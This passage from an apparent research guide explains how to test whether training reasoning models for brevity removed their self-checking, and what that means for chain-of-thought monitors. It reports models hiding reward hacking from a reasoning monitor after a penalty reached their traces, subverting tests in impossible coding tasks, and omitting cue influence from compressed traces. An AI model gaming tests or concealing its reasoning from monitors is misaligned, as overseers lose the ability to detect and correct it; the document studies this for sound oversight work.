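1. Find the component in the starting model. The investigator compares activity after errors and after correct steps, and looks for heads whose removal stops the model from correcting the errors. In the goat problem, good candidates are heads that connect a stated answer to the 56 legs in the question. The later steps need a different set of problems.
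2. Confirm that the component still responds to errors in the shortened model. If it doesn't, the investigator has to search again, because training may have moved the same function to other heads.
3. Disable the component in the shortened model, starting just after a planted error, and let the model continue. The errors should be ones that this model rarely checks in writing. The investigator records how often it recovers without a written check, and how often it still answers correctly when the trace contains no error.
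4. Repeat the test with random sets of heads of the same size from the same layers.

The timing in the third step matters because a model needs the number 56 to set up the equation as well as to check the answer. Switching off the heads from the beginning could stop it from solving the problem at all.

To disable the heads, the investigator can replace their activity with its average after correct steps in other problems, rather than setting it to zero. This removes the sign of an error while keeping the activity in its usual range. Activity from the correct version of the same problem would be a bad choice, because it might carry the right answer into the altered run.

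These invented figures show how to read the results, including recovery scaled by accuracy without an error.

| What the investigator disables in the shortened model | Recovery without a written check | Accuracy without an error | Scaled recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 95% | 63% |
| Random heads | 57% | 92% | 62% |
| The component, if unwritten checks depend on it | 25% | 91% | 27% |
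| The component, if unwritten checks do not depend on it | 56% | 92% | 61% |
| The component, if the damage is general | 25% | 45% | 56% |

Recovery falls to 25% in two of these cases, but it falls much further than general accuracy in only one. That case would be strong evidence that the shortened model uses the component to recover from errors.

Recovering from an error requires both noticing it and repairing it, and the component may be necessary only for the repair. To test this, the investigator can turn the component off and add "That is wrong" after the planted error. If the model then recovers as often as it does with the component on, it can still repair errors, and turning the component off removed its ability to notice them.

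The investigator can also run the test in reverse. After the model gives a correct answer, the investigator inserts the activity that normally follows an error. A model that acts on this signal should sometimes abandon the right answer or start checking it.

To find out whether the length penalty moved checking inside, the investigator has to run the same test on the starting and control models, using continuations without a written check. If recovery in those continuations depends on the component just as much, the shortened model has kept an ability it already had. If the dependence is much stronger in the shortened model than in the other two, the penalty probably increased it.

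### Backup components and off-target damage

A model may keep recovering from errors after the investigator disables a component it normally uses. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer's effect increased to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for individual attention heads across models of different sizes and families. The compensation is imperfect, so disabling a component usually still has a small effect.

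Some of this compensation may not be a true backup. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some of the components that seem to compensate were already working against the removed component in the intact model. The same paper shows that setting a component to zero and setting it to its average intervene with different strengths. An investigator should therefore disable the component in more than one way and see whether the result holds.

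Because backup heads can take over for disabled ones, a large and specific drop in recovery is much more informative than no drop. If recovery doesn't drop, the investigator can disable larger sets of heads, including any that become more active once the first set is off. The R1 distillation in the CountDown study shows how large the set may need to be.

But disabling more heads raises the risk of damaging something else. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), a model with selected heads set to zero sometimes never reached a final answer and sometimes mixed names and quantities from the prompt's worked examples into the question. Either problem would look like a failure to recover. Some models are also fragile in general. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*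 (2026), the Mistral model got much worse whether the researchers disabled selected heads or random ones.

*CircuitLens* (2026) chooses heads in a way that avoids some of this damage. It compares the effect of removing each head on 50 Olympiad-style problems with the effect on 50 trivial sums, to find heads that matter for reasoning in particular. An investigator looking for a checking component could similarly choose heads whose removal does much more harm after an error than after a correct step.

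After the planted error "2g = 18" in the goat problem, an increase in the answer "9" suggests that the model has lost a check, while an increase in unfinished or unrelated answers suggests general damage. If the model keeps recovering from the error until it can no longer solve ordinary problems, the test cannot distinguish a model whose check has many backups from one that never used the wrong step.

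## Combine the tests into a verdict

No single test identifies all five explanations, so the investigator has to combine the tests. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the shortened model, compared with a control model on the same problems. Recovery here includes errors the model repairs with or without a written check. A dagger marks a prediction that at least two explanations share.

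| Explanation | Written checks, by a validated judge | First-attempt accuracy | Recovery from planted errors | Correctness signal just after an answer | Fall in recovery when the signal is disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking moved inside | Fewer† | Same† | Same† | Stronger | Larger |
| Checking stopped | Fewer† | Same† | Lower† | Same† | Same† |
| Checks in other words | Same | Same† | Same† | Same† | Same† |
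| First attempts improved | Fewer† | Higher | Lower† | Same† | Same† |
| Checks were decorative | Fewer† | Same† | Same† | Same† | Same† |

No single result is unique to stopped checking, so identifying it requires both lower recovery and unchanged first attempts. Every result expected if the checks were decorative is also expected under another explanation. Positive evidence that they were decorative therefore has to come from the starting model, whose answers should be equally accurate with and without the check.

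Two cells are less certain than they look. A model whose first attempts improved may still recover from errors as well as before. Checking could also move inside without strengthening the signal, if training only taught the model to act on a signal it already had. The last column is therefore better evidence than the one before it.

Several explanations can be true at once, so almost any set of results will fit some combination of them. It helps to write down what each explanation predicts before testing. Kou and colleagues wrote down their predictions first, and some of them failed. They had expected the word "wait" to lose its connection with errors during training, but the connection grew stronger.

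### Start with the cheap tests

1. Count the written checks. This takes ordinary traces and some human labelling. If the shortened model writes as many checks per problem as the control model, in whatever words, the investigator can stop.
2. Score the first answers in the same traces, which costs almost nothing extra. Better first answers mean the model needs fewer checks, but they don't show what it does after a mistake, so this is not a place to stop.
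3. Find out whether the lost checks had affected the starting model's answers. If they made no difference on these problems, no error correction is missing and the investigator can stop.
4. Plant errors. With 1,500 errors, a clean copy of each and ten continuations per copy, three models have to produce 90,000 continuations. If the shortened model recovers clearly less often than the control model, its error correction has got worse, and the investigator can stop unless the reason matters.
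5. Train probes on the hidden states. This is most useful when recovery has held up and the investigator wants to know how.
6. Disable the component that seems to do the checking. This costs the most, because the investigator has to search for the component in each model, but no other test can show that recovery depends on it.

A verdict that checking has stopped applies only to the kind of problem tested. If disabling components has no effect, the result is inconclusive. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes the general point that failing to isolate a compact mechanism does not show that none exists.

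### Without access to the weights

An outside tester without the weights can't run the last two tests and usually can't train a control model. The behavioural tests can still identify rewording, better first attempts and worse error correction. But if the model writes fewer checks and recovers from errors as often as before, these tests can't fully distinguish checking that moved inside from written checks that never affected the answer.

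If the starting model recovers from errors more often when it writes a check than when it doesn't, its written checks were useful. If the shortened model recovers just as often without writing checks, something has replaced them. That could be an unwritten check or a recalculation from the question, and the answers would look the same either way.

Commercial services can make these tests impossible. To plant an error in a model's own reasoning, the tester has to write the start of its response, which is called prefilling. Anthropic allows prefilling on some of its Claude models and rejects it on others. It also encrypts the reasoning it returns, so outsiders cannot count the written checks. Tsui tested two older Claude models and found blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%, but notes that most closed models do not allow prefilling. The tester can still put the error in the user's message, but that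 only shows whether the model is able to correct it.

### An example with two difficulty bands

In this invented example, an investigator plants one error in a reasoning trace for each of 500 easy and 500 hard problems, and each model continues each trace once.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model recovers | 450 (90%) | 250 (50%) | 700 (70%) |
| Shortened model recovers | 445 (89%) | 155 (31%) | 600 (60%) |
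| Fall in percentage points | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Standard error of the fall | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The standard error measures how much the fall would typically vary by chance. For two recovery rates *p₁* and *p₂*, each from *n* errors, it is

√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*).

The fall on hard problems is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance. On easy problems it is half a standard error, so the test detects no loss. The pooled fall of 10 points depends on the mix of easy and hard problems, and neither band fell by that amount. With 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones, the same two models would differ by only 2.8 points.

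The investigator needs to know accuracy on the clean copies before concluding that checking got worse on hard problems. If it was 80% for the starting model and 78% for the shortened one, scaled recovery fell from 63% to 40%, which is a real loss of error correction. But if clean accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, scaled recovery is about 62% for both models, and the shortened model has just become less reliable. Training for brevity can make a model less reliable. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers per question before and after such training, and in the settings where faithfulness fell, the share of answers matching the model's most common one dropped by 1 to 9 points.

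They compared the trained models only with the starting models, so ordinary training could account for some of that drop. The same doubt applies to the 19-point drop here. If a control model recovers from 48% of the hard errors, further training explains at most a small part of the drop, and the remaining 17 points are probably due to the pressure for brevity. If the control model recovers from only 33%, most of the drop would have happened anyway. One run of each kind may not be enough, since in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* accuracy collapsed in one of two runs that differed only in their random seed.

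On easy problems, the test detected no loss, but recovery could still have fallen, since the 95% interval runs from a rise of 2.8 points to a fall of 4.8. To claim that recovery is unchanged, the investigator has to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand and then show that the true difference is smaller. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing this margin on a practical requirement rather than a round number. With both models recovering from about 90% of errors, showing that their recovery rates are within 2 points of each other would take about 2,800 errors per model.

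Two models can also repair the same number of errors without repairing the same ones. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 145 comparisons where a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right. In the invented example, the shortened model's net loss of 5 recoveries could mean that it lost 5 on easy problems, or that it lost 45 and gained 40.

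High recovery on easy problems is also weak evidence of an unwritten check, because a model can often solve them without using the altered step, as Jia and Mu's results on GSM8K suggest.

The difficulty bands should be based on the starting model's accuracy in separate runs. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used three bands, with boundaries at 25% and 75% accuracy. In Qwen3 models without further training, response length affected accuracy mainly in the middle band. An investigator may learn little from the hardest band, because a model that almost never solves a problem has few recoveries that training could remove.

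Brevity may not do the most harm on harder problems, either. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write less, its accuracy improved on many problems that it had solved 25% to 50% of the time. Some of that gain could be chance if the runs used to group problems by solve rate also served as the baseline, because a model tends to score higher on a retest of problems where it was unlucky the first time.

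### How many errors to plant

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p₁* to *p₂* at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

planted errors. For a fall from 62% to 57%, this is 7.85 × 0.481 / 0.0025, or about 1,500 per model. The 500 errors per band in the example can reliably detect only a fall of about 9 points from 50%. Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many errors.

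These figures were calculated as if the two models' results were unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which removes the variation due to some questions being harder than others. If both models continue the same altered traces and get different outcomes on 20% of them, about 620 errors are enough to detect the same 5-point fall.

Planting several errors in one problem has the opposite effect, because results from the same problem are related. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this relationship made the standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by resampling whole questions. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. An investigator could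 run this comparison on the starting model before testing the shortened one.

Sampling extra continuations of the same trace reduces some of the noise in the results. In one of Miller's examples, taking ten answers to each of 198 questions instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The rest of the noise comes from the choice of questions, so only more questions will reduce it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, since this changes the behaviour under test.

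Running several tests in several bands also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for the number of comparisons and calculate the sample size.

### When the results conflict

The most important conflict between the tests arises when a probe finds a strong correctness signal but the model recovers poorly from errors. If the signal remains after controlling for difficulty and wording, the model has information about the error but does not act on it. The verdict is then that error correction has failed, however well the probe performs.

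Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found this pattern in four small models, one of which they also tested in its reasoning mode. They planted errors in chains of arithmetic questions and trained probes to tell corrupted chains from clean ones. The probes did this with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, but they were close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

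Some of that signal may have come from numbers that merely looked out of place. Most of it appeared after a single layer, which can do little arithmetic, and some of the planted errors were obvious, such as a value ten times too large.

Phan and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they report that hidden states differ between traces where the model recovers and traces where it doesn't. However, they averaged the hidden states over the final answer, where the model has already written the right or wrong number. Goel and colleagues measured them before the model answered, which better tests whether a signal predicts recovery.

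A model may also fail to act because it can't repair the error. Subhnil and colleagues call a wrong trace a "capability gap" if the model could not have reached the right answer even from the start, and a "near miss" if it still could at every point they tested. When Yuan and colleagues asked two models to retry only their wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one point. Even perfect error detection would hardly have helped, so their results look more like a problem with repair. As in the test that disables a component, telling the shortened model that the planted step is wrong can show whether it can repair the error.

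The opposite conflict occurs when the model recovers well but a linear probe finds no signal. The model may be ignoring the altered step, or the signal may take a form the probe can't read. If the model recovers well and the signal is strong but disabling it changes nothing, the model may have backup components or may not need the signal. In both cases the investigator should leave open whether the model ran a check without writing it out or bypassed the error.

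### What to disclose

Small choices in the set-up can change the results without any change in the model. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took nearly finished traces and had a model continue them with or without a long unrelated input in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 46% of the continuations with the input, compared with 21% without it, and used words such as "wait" less often when the input was present.

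The text around a planted error also affects the result. According to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, whether QwQ starts checking itself depends on the style of the partial trace it is given. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a wrong answer line at the end of a correct solution often overrides the steps before it, even when the model wrote those steps itself. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models can keep their accuracy after an insertion by writing more, often over 50% more. A model whose reasoning became shorter after training may still be checking in writing if it recovers this way.

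A report of these tests should therefore disclose:

- the reward formula, the token limit in training, the version of the model tested, and how the control model was trained
- the prompts, temperature and token limit in testing, and the share of responses cut off
- the judge's error rate for each model, measured against human labels
- the kind and position of the planted errors, and which model wrote the traces
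- accuracy on the clean copies and the length of the continuations
- results for each difficulty band, with the number of problems, standard errors that allow for related results, and any margin set in advance
- every test and comparison, including those that found nothing, with the outcome for each planted error.

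## What the loss of written checks means for monitors

A monitor can use a written check as a sign that the model tested its answer, as a sign of doubt, or as a place where the model reveals what influenced it. The loss in each case depends on whether the checking moved inside the model or stopped.

### What a monitor loses

In the goat problem, anyone who reads "32 + 24 = 56" can see what the model compared and can redo the sum. If the checking moved inside, the model still tests its answer, so a missing written check is no reason to trust the answer less. But the monitor can't see how good the test was. The model might have compared its answer with the 56 legs in the question, or only compared two of its own numbers, as the consistency heads in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study do. If the checking stopped, answers without a written check are untested, and more of the model's slips will reach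 the user.

Signs of doubt matter most when there are too many traces to read. A reviewer who can read only one trace in twenty might choose those in which the model rechecked its work. If the checking moved inside, accuracy hasn't changed, but a trace that ends in a doubtful answer may look just like one that ends in a confident answer, so the reviewer needs another way to choose. If the checking stopped, the reviewer has the same problem and also has more errors to find.

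Written checks can also reveal influences unrelated to arithmetic. Suppose a question mentions that a professor thinks the answer is B. A model that has reached C may then write, "But the professor says B, so I probably made a mistake." If the model now reconsiders internally, the professor's opinion can change the answer without leaving a written record. If the model has stopped reconsidering, the opinion can still influence its first attempt, which may or may not mention it. A model that still checks internally could therefore be harder to monitor for such influences than one that has stopped checking.

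### Recalibrating the monitor

A monitor that learned what "wait" means from the starting model will misjudge the shortened one. The planted-error figures for OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, and for its two hypothetical shortened versions, show by how much. If one step in ten is wrong, "wait" and its absence have these meanings:

| Model | Chance of an error when "wait" follows | Chance of an error when it does not |
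|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 24% | 3.8% |
| Shortened, equally sensitive to errors | 49% | 7.5% |
| Shortened, less sensitive to errors | 14% | 8.9% |

The model in the middle row distinguishes errors from correct steps as well as before, but the old figures are wrong for it. Steps without a "wait" are twice as likely to contain an error as the monitor expects, and a "wait" is a much stronger sign of an error. In the bottom row, the presence or absence of a "wait" gives little information about whether a step contains an error.

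To recalibrate, the investigator runs the shortened model on problems with known answers that resemble the ones it will face in use. A validated judge sorts the responses by whether they contain a check, and the investigator measures the error rate in each group and difficulty band. Estimating an error rate of about 7.5% to within 2 points takes about 670 responses. Any errors in these responses should be the model's own rather than planted, because models detect planted errors more often. The investigator has to repeat these measurements for each new version of the model.

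If the shortened model still checks its work but words the checks differently, only the monitor needs to change. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe monitorability as depending on both what the model writes and what the monitor can extract from it. In their example, a trace in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't understand French.

### Faithfulness after training for brevity

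Lewis-Lim and colleagues have the broadest evidence on what shortened traces still reveal. They trained each of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods: ThinkPrune's token limit, L1's target lengths and Kimi k1.5's comparison within groups. They tested the L1 models at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of 15 settings across the three methods.

They measure faithfulness by how well a trace helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, the model decides whether a patient has diabetes. A second language model, the predictor, sees that question and answer and guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient. It guesses once without the trace and once with it. If its accuracy is *a₀* without the trace and *a₁* with it, then

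*faithfulness* = (*a₁* − *a₀*) / (1 − *a₀*).

Faithfulness is the share of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy that the trace provides. For Qwen3-4B before training, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 77.5%, or 10.9 of a possible 33.4 points, so faithfulness was 32.7%. After training with the group comparison, traces were 75% shorter and faithfulness was 23.0%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. It stayed about the same in three and rose in one, from 29.8% to 33.1%, even though the traces there had shrunk by 65%.

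Most of the loss in prediction accuracy came from less consistent answers rather than from the traces. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 60% of the time, no predictor can exceed 60% accuracy on that question, whatever the trace contains. The fall in this limit explains more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings.

The diabetes questions show how this happens. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still cited prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Faithfulness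 on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Lost checks could produce this pattern, since a model that no longer compares its answer with its reasoning would leave more mismatches uncorrected. Other effects of training could also produce it, and the researchers did not count checks.

Reading the trace made predictors less accurate when the model's answer differed between the two similar questions. It lowered their accuracy by 2 to 3 points before training, and by a further 3 to 8 points after training in 10 of the 15 settings. A trace can name the main factor correctly and still mislead a reader about which small change would reverse the answer.

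### Whether a monitor can still detect an influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measure monitorability by adding a cue to the prompt and asking a monitor, which sees only the trace, whether the cue influenced the answer. They score the monitor with g-mean², a measure from Guan and colleagues. In its basic form, this is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike plain accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how common the influence is, which matters when comparing models that are influenced by cues at different rates.

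A model might have given the cued answer even without the cue. Suppose it gives that answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. The cue then accounts for at least 40 of the 60 points, or two-thirds of the cued answers, so a good monitor should flag at least two-thirds of them. If the monitor flags half, its adjusted hit rate is 0.50 / 0.67, or 0.75. The researchers multiply this by √(*s₀* × *s₁*). Here *s₀* is the share of responses without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and *s₁* is the same share for responses where the model saw the cue but did not give the cued answer. If *s₀* is 0.95 and *s₁* is 0.90, the score is about 0.69.

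One set of cues described the user's views, to test whether the model adjusted its answer to please them. Monitorability fell by no more than 0.08 in any trained model, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. The short traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it.

The other cues named a wrong answer to a medical question and said, for example, that most of the user's colleagues believed it. Monitorability usually fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models. For Qwen3-4B it went from 0.87 to 0.62.

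The drop depended more on how far training had compressed the traces than on how long they were. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A fixed minimum trace length would therefore be a poor safeguard.

Heavily compressed traces hid the cue in two ways. Qwen3-8B's traces often left it out. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the cue in 40%, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B's traces more often mentioned the cue as agreeing with a conclusion supposedly reached on clinical grounds. That happened in 37% of such responses, up from 11%.

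The cues' influence on answers can grow while the monitorability score stays the same, because the score measures only how well a monitor can see that influence. The group comparison made Olmo3-7B's answers about 15 percentage points more susceptible to one of the medical cues.

### Why other researchers found more openness

The researchers who applied Arora and Zanette's reward to Qwen3-4B found that traces became more faithful as they got shorter. They gave models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and kept only the responses where the model switched to the hinted answer. A language model judged whether each trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The share of traces that did so increased with the strength of the length penalty and the number of training steps, and the same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model.

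Arora and Zanette reported that faithfulness fell. They searched the traces for words such as "stanford" and "professor", which show only that the model mentioned the hint. When the later researchers tested Arora and Zanette's models and counted mentions, they reproduced the earlier figures within the margin of error for all but one version. When they counted admissions that the answer depended on the hint, the trend reversed. So the two groups disagree about what to count, not about how the models behave.

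Suppose a model writes "The professor thinks it's B, but I should work this out myself" in its reasoning, and then settles on B. A keyword search counts this trace as faithful, but a judge looking for an admission does not, because the model denies that the hint mattered.

| What the researchers measured | What a trace must do to score well | Change after training for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Help a reader predict answers to similar questions | Fell in 11 of 15 settings |
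| Monitorability | Let a monitor tell when a cue changed the answer | Mostly held, but fell under heavy compression |
| Mentions of a hint | Contain words from the hint | Fell |
| Admissions of a hint | Give the hint as a reason for the answer | Rose |

Shorter responses do not fully explain the rise in admissions. Under the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for response length. They could not find the cause. Selection may explain part of it, because a model trained to give shorter responses may switch to the hint on different questions from the starting model, and some questions may lead to admissions more often than others. The hint's position in the prompt also changed the rates a good deal.

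The medical cues seem to give the opposite result, since compressed traces stopped presenting the cue as a reason. The degree of compression may explain the difference. The hint researchers could not shorten traces much further without damaging the model, while the large drops in monitorability came only with the tightest compression target.

None of these four measures shows whether self-checking survived, because how often a model mentions hints doesn't reveal whether it tests its answers.

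### Measures that developers use

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) presents 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the model's prompt and test whether a monitor can detect the change's influence, as in the medical questions. "Process" evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and test whether a monitor can find one of those solutions in the trace. "Outcome-property" evaluations use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. For example, a model that passes the tests in an impossible coding task must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find evidence of that decision.

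In these evaluations, monitors that read only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. OpenAI also found that monitorability improved when a model thought for longer. This is compatible with the finding that absolute length predicts little across shortened models, because OpenAI varied a setting on the same model, and both results therefore concern the length of a model's traces relative to its own usual length. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, but Guan and colleagues give length penalties as a reason to expect it to decline.

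Process evaluations could be adapted to look for checks. Squaring both sides of √(*x* + 6) = *x* gives two candidates, 3 and −2, and only 3 satisfies the original equation. If the right-hand side is −*x* instead, the candidates are the same but only −2 works, so a model that always discards negative numbers would fail. A model that reliably solves both versions must have some way of telling the candidates apart, and a monitor can look for that test in the trace. If the shortened model still solves both but its traces no longer show why it rejected a candidate, it is probably making the comparison without writing it down.

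In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. On difficult benchmarks, five models from 2025 averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and at least 95% for coverage.

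A trace can get full marks on both scores even if it contains no check or raises a false alarm. In one example from the scoring instructions, the task is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A trace that applies the Pythagorean theorem and finds the answer, 5, receives a 4 on both scores. A trace that then adds "Oh, wait, that's wrong", followed by an invented law and a wrong result, also receives a 4 on both, as long as its final answer is still 5.

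Emmons and colleagues also score only traces that led to a correct answer, because they want to measure transparency and not ability. This excludes most of the harm from a model that stops checking, because that harm appears as uncorrected errors. A drop in accuracy would show some of it, but coverage could stay perfect on the traces that still led to correct answers.

Coverage may be more useful for detecting unwritten repairs. In the recoveries that Phan and colleagues observed, a trace could end at $20 and the model would then answer $18. Such a trace lacks at least one step needed to reach $18, so its coverage score should be lower. If coverage fell after training while accuracy held, the investigator would have an easily obtained reason to look for checking that had moved inside the model. But the rater might miss a single wrong sum in an otherwise complete trace, so the investigator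 would need to test it on such traces.

OpenAI currently describes its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but cautions that this may change. High legibility and monitorability scores support that description, but they are not evidence that the models still check their answers.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning itself

If a monitor finds fewer mentions of a behaviour, the behaviour has not necessarily become rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, in which a model exploits how a program scores a task instead of doing the task properly. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the results do not describe the training of Gemini 4 Argon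 itself.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, probably caused the fall in mentions.

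Suppose the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 went unmentioned and 89 appeared in the trace. By the end there were 126, of which about 46 went unmentioned and 80 appeared. A monitor that counted hacking words would have shown a large drop in hacking, and one that correctly identified every hack discussed in a trace would have shown a 10% drop. Hacking had actually increased by about a quarter, and unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

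An ordinary length penalty treats a sentence admitting to a shortcut like any other sentence of the same length, so it creates no special incentive to remove the admission. In Google's run, by contrast, the penalty depended on what the reasoning revealed, so a model could earn a higher reward by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the trace. The run is therefore only indirect evidence about Arora and Zanette's method. It is a closer match for *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, whose reward penalises words such as "wait" and "verify", although these are signs of checking rather than misbehaviour. That method could teach a model to express less doubt without becoming less uncertain.

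*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's, and warns that later models could inherit obscured reasoning if developers use the affected models' traces to start their training. This is plausible, because Kou and colleagues found that "wait" spreads between models through training text. The same account notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on being able to monitor traces, which limits how far the accidents undermine the report's conclusions.

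### Keep the pressure for brevity moderate

A developer can avoid much of the problem by shortening traces less, since the large losses in monitorability came with the tightest length target. The limit should be set relative to the length of the starting model's traces on the same tasks, because absolute length was a poor guide.

Even when the average is moderate, checks may disappear completely on easy problems, where advantage normalisation concentrates the pressure. Moderate pressure does not guarantee faithfulness either. Olmo3-7B lost 18 points of faithfulness with the most generous of the three L1 targets, slightly more than with the tighter ones. The developer therefore has to measure checks and consistency in each difficulty band during training.

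Keeping longer traces uses computing that shorter ones would have saved. OpenAI suggests that this computing could also be used to run a smaller model that thinks for longer in place of a larger model that thinks briefly. In its experiments, this gave much better monitorability with a small loss of ability, which it calls a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be chance. The smaller model may also take longer to answer.

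### Ask for a separate check

The model can also answer briefly and then check its answer in a separate passage. Even with a 200-token check added to every response, Arora and Zanette's most strongly penalised 7-billion-parameter model would average about 1,900 tokens, less than half its original average. A developer could reduce this further by asking for the check only when an answer has serious consequences.

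OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. Monitorability improved when the monitor could read the reasoning the model wrote in response, especially if the original reasoning had been brief. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply. The researchers who studied hints found that a model trained for brevity was also more likely than its starting model to admit using a hint when asked afterwards, even when both models read the same trace.

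These experiments concern what influenced an answer, not whether the answer is right, but there is some evidence for corrections too. Adding "Wait" after an error greatly reduced the blind spot in Tsui's models, and telling the shortened Qwen3-4B to work step by step made it check every word for spelling errors again.

A model can write a check on request without really testing its answer. Rewarding it just for including a check would encourage this, so any reward should depend on whether the check reaches the correct verdict. The developer should also plant wrong answers and measure how often the requested check rejects them, although a model that rejects most planted answers may still miss its own errors.

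### Verify the answer outside the model

A program can substitute 8 goats and 12 hens into the original problem, run code against tests, or compare a quotation with its source. Such a check provides direct evidence that the answer was tested. It works equally well whether the model's own checking moved inside or stopped, and it doesn't need recalibrating when the model's style changes.

The main difficulty is building the verifier, and many tasks have none. A program can confirm that a number satisfies an equation, but not that a medical recommendation is wise. A second language model can review such answers, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, and its error rate then needs measuring.

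Outside verification also cannot replace a trace as evidence of how the model reached its answer. In the impossible coding tasks from Guan and colleagues, the model passed the tests because it had interfered with them. A developer who verifies answers with tests still needs a way to detect improper methods, and has to keep the model from interfering with the tests.

### Monitor the hidden states

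An activation monitor reads hidden states while the model runs, usually with a probe like those that predict correctness. It could detect signs of doubt that no longer appear in the text. If checking has moved inside, the monitor may offer the only direct view of it. The monitor could also help if checking has stopped, because hidden states sometimes contain information about an error that the model does not act on. However, the signal that Goel and colleagues found was a poor guide to which errors would lead to a wrong answer.

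A linear probe takes very little compute to run, but it requires access to the hidden states, labelled examples from the shortened model, and fresh validation after each round of training. It can also produce many false alarms. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It will flag 23% of all answers, and only about one in six of those will be wrong. The probe may be accurate enough to select answers for a written check or human review, but not to reject answers automatically.

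There is little direct evidence on how well activation monitors work for models trained for brevity. Guan and colleagues designed their evaluations so that a monitor could use activations in place of text, which would let a developer compare the two kinds of monitor on the same brevity-trained model. With either kind, it is safer to use the monitor's verdicts to test the model than to reward it during training. A model that gets more reward when a monitor detects nothing can learn to produce less evidence for the monitor to detect, as happened with the written reasoning in Google's run.
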